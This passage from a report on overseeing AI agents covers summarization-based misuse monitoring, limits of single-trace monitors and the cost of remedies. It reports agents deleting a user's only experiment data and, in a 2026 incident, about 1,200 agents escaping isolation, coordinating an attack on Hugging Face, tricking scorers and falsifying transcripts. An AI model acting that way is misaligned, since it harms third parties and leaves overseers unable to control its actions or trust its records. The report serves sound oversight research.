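Rahman and colleagues also audited the runs for safety and found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that had passed their tests. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. A reviewer who saw only that unit would see an error message followed by a sensible-looking fix, and couldn't recognize the harm without knowing what the directory contained. The count of 65 is uncertain because the researchers say they found candidates with a keyword scan, but also report that a simple pattern search misses 77% of the unsafe actions.

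A reviewer who sees the whole run may still miss the cause. Six leading models were given complete runs and asked to find the first mistake. The best accuracy was 26.8% on coding runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. A much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labeled steps did better than all six, so some of the difficulty comes from a lack of training rather than the length of the record.

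### Harm that appears only across sessions

A user who asks an agent to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single session may look the same in both cases, but a few hundred sessions from the same user would look different.

In 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic looks for such patterns:

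1. A language model summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any effects on the outside world.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions.
3. People review the reports with the most worrying ratings.

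The instructions list known kinds of harm but also tell the model to flag others. This led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't cover.

Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. At those rates, a set of 300 summaries would include about 12 that are too inaccurate and six that omit too much. Those errors hardly matter for a click farm, which repeats the same act many times. They could matter if information is collected in one session and misused in another. The summarizer may omit the information because it looks unimportant in the first session, and a rater who sees only that session would probably also consider it unimportant.

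The reports on overall patterns are harder to check. If a report suggested a violation and the reviewer agreed, the reviewer read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This procedure is better at catching false alarms than missed harm, because nobody reads the original interactions when a report looks harmless. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice but gave no figure. Grouping by user also separates one person's activity if they spread it over several accounts. Anthropic has another system, Clio, that looks for patterns across many users.

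In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested hierarchical summarization on CUAHarm, their misuse benchmark of 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords. In one setup, a monitor that judged the agent step by step caught 75.0% of the tasks, and summarization added 3.9 percentage points, or two tasks. One version of the paper reports a gain of at most 4%, and a later version reports up to 13%, which would be about seven tasks if calculated the same way.

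Neither version tests the method's purpose, which is to find patterns across sessions, because each task ends within 15 steps. The researchers also report the share of harmful tasks that the monitor flagged but not how often it flagged harmless ones, so a monitor that flagged every task would score 100%.

The same experiments show how much a verdict can depend on context. Without the task instruction and the agent's reasoning, detection fell from 75.0% to 63.9%, although the two figures come from somewhat different sets of tasks. In one case, the agent copied photos into an upload folder. The monitor approved the action when it saw only the commands, but objected when the agent's reasoning showed that the user wanted the transfer done "stealthily".

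### Harm spread across agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer.

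Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A reviewer with a single transcript could therefore have found misconduct, but couldn't have seen how large the effort was or how the agents had divided the work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments whose results were useful only to other agents. Without the agents' messages, a reviewer might mistake such a run for an ordinary crash.

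To see the joint effort, the investigators regrouped the record in several ways, starting with messages. The shared store held 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files that the agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators used pattern-matching rules to reassemble the files, which left about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They also used the rules to sort the messages into types such as questions, results and attempts at coordination.

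Messages were often unintelligible on their own, so a language model went through the transcripts to find the important messages that each agent had written or read, which linked senders with readers and added context. Another model then assigned each message to a workstream, such as tricking the scorer or attacking Hugging Face. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack. The model couldn't reliably distinguish attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories.

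They also followed chains of assignment. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that led back to this coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could be between about a sixth and nearly half, but even a sixth would be around 200 agents.

The choice of transcripts greatly affected what Wijk and colleagues could learn. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts selected for signs of intrusion, which turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They couldn't tell from these how sophisticated the coordination was. They could follow the large projects from one agent to the next only after receiving about 1,200 transcripts selected for any contact with the main message board.

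The order of events was also uncertain because the transcripts didn't record when each action happened. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The median error in their tests was about 12 seconds, but some estimates may be off by hours.

The most serious limit the investigators describe is their reliance on AI analysts. GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only part of it. They found errors and poor judgment, and the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the AI analysts had lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

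### When the record is incomplete or false

A record can be false as well as hard to interpret. In the OpenAI incident, agents had falsified commands or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. They were trying to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The cases that investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize. Subtler changes would be harder to find, so 7% is a minimum.

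A false entry may mislead a reviewer more easily than a missing one, because the unit looks complete and the result plausible. The agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts, but someone who reviewed only a later unit wouldn't have seen them. The investigators' first scan for deception also missed the alterations, which they found by adding a scan specifically for tampering.

Most transcripts also lacked a small amount of activity, partly because resets had erased recent steps. To measure the gaps, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages, only the likely agent for six, and no source for the last one. The transcripts therefore covered nearly all the agents involved but only a little over 90% of their activity on the board.

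Other overseers can use this kind of check if they have a second record, such as the log of a server that received the agent's requests. The second record must be trustworthy. Agents tried to edit or delete messages on the board, and the investigators saw no attempt succeed but couldn't rule out that one had.

### Faults that a single trace can't show

Even a complete and accurate transcript may not contain enough information to reveal a failure. Suppose a company's agent serves many customers, and one asks which delivery address is on file. The agent replies with an ordinary-looking address. If the address belongs to another customer, the agent has leaked private data, but the transcript may look exactly like a correct one.

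Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well any monitor can do in such a case. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of clean runs that it approves. For a monitor that reads one trace,

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different clean and faulty traces are. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same traces equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same trace. To see where the limit comes from, let A be the set of traces that the monitor approves. If a clean run falls in A with probability P₀(A) and a leak does so with probability P₁(A), balanced accuracy is

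1/2 × [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = 1/2 + 1/2 × [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

TV is the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) over all choices of A. If TV is 0, a monitor can do no better than guess, and if TV is 0.2, its accuracy can be at most 60%. A longer trace helps only if it makes the two kinds of run easier to tell apart.

Xu points out that other faults also consist of a difference between runs, such as a model deliberately underperforming or behaving differently when it believes someone is watching. These faults may still leave some evidence in a single trace, for instance if the model's reasoning mentions a test. TV is then above 0, and a monitor can use that evidence.

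Monitors don't always use the evidence they have. In some of Xu's tests the leak was obvious, such as a blood type in answer to a question about an address. A 20-line program caught every one, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. When Xu told some of these models to check whether the answer gave the kind of information requested, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may do better, but the limit applies to them too.

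When the trace contains no evidence, a monitor needs information from outside it. One option is to repeat the request after changing the other customers' data. If the answer changes, the data has leaked. Xu compared several kinds of help, using six to nine models for each:

| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A comparison rule and an instruction to imagine a second run | 50.4% |
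| The correct value, with no comparison rule | 68.2% |
| A real second run and a comparison rule | 90.0% |
| The correct value and a comparison rule | 100% |

Imagining a second run didn't help, because the models guessed its result correctly only 1.2% of the time.

### What the remedies cost

Overlapping units help when cause and consequence are close together. If units are L steps long and neighboring units share m steps, any two steps up to m apart appear together in at least one unit. The reviewer reads each step about L/(L − m) times. With units of 20 components, an overlap of seven would cover about nine in ten of the unsafe actions in Chen and colleagues' data and increase the reading by a little over half. An overlap of 17 would cover them all but require 6.7 times as much reading. Reviewing the whole run again as it grows lets the reviewer see every earlier step, but has the drawback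 described earlier.

Reading the units in pairs would catch any fault that shows when two units are read together. With 12 units, each would appear in 11 pairs, so the reviewer would read everything 11 times. The 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident would make 719,400 pairs. Reading in pairs would still miss the overspending, which shows only when someone adds up seven purchases.

A running summary greatly reduces the reading, since each reviewer sees only the current unit and a short account of what came before. It can carry a total from unit to unit, but only if someone decided to include it. Mistakes also carry over, so if the summary wrongly records that the user approved a deletion, every later reviewer may accept it. Reviewers can check such a statement if the summary cites the original steps, as Anthropic's reports do.

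Dividing the record a second time, by file, account or other resource, brings together steps that are far apart. Grouping by payment account would put all ten purchases in one unit, and grouping by directory could put a deletion beside the steps that created the files. The reviewer then reads every step at least twice, and more often if it involves several resources. The groups can also be incomplete, as when an agent pays from two accounts. An overseer also has to know which resource matters. OpenAI's agents left their messages in a store meant for software packages, so nobody would have grouped the record by message until someone found them there. The agents also exchanged some files through other services.

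Random samples of the original record work well for checking summaries but poorly for finding rare faults. If reviewers read a random tenth of the units, they have a 10% chance of reading any particular unit and only a 1% chance of reading both units in a particular pair. Samples are more useful for estimating how often the summaries miss harm, provided the samples include users the system cleared. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen cleared cases and find no harm, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cleared cases involve harm. But people then read the conversations of users who have given no cause for suspicion, which Sumers and colleagues describe as a privacy concern.

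Review across runs can reveal the most but is also the most expensive. The OpenAI investigation took six days on the company's premises and used about $400,000 worth of model calls, which OpenAI provided free. An overseer also needs a reliable way to match messages with agents and to put events from different runs in order.

A language model may word the same answer differently each time, so anyone comparing a run with a repeat of it has to decide which differences count. When Xu compared only the requested piece of information, monitors caught 99.7% of the leaks in it but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean responses. With the narrow comparison, balanced accuracy rose from 88.4% with two runs to 99.3% with four. Each repeat requires another run in a copy of the environment where a payment or an email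 has no real effect.
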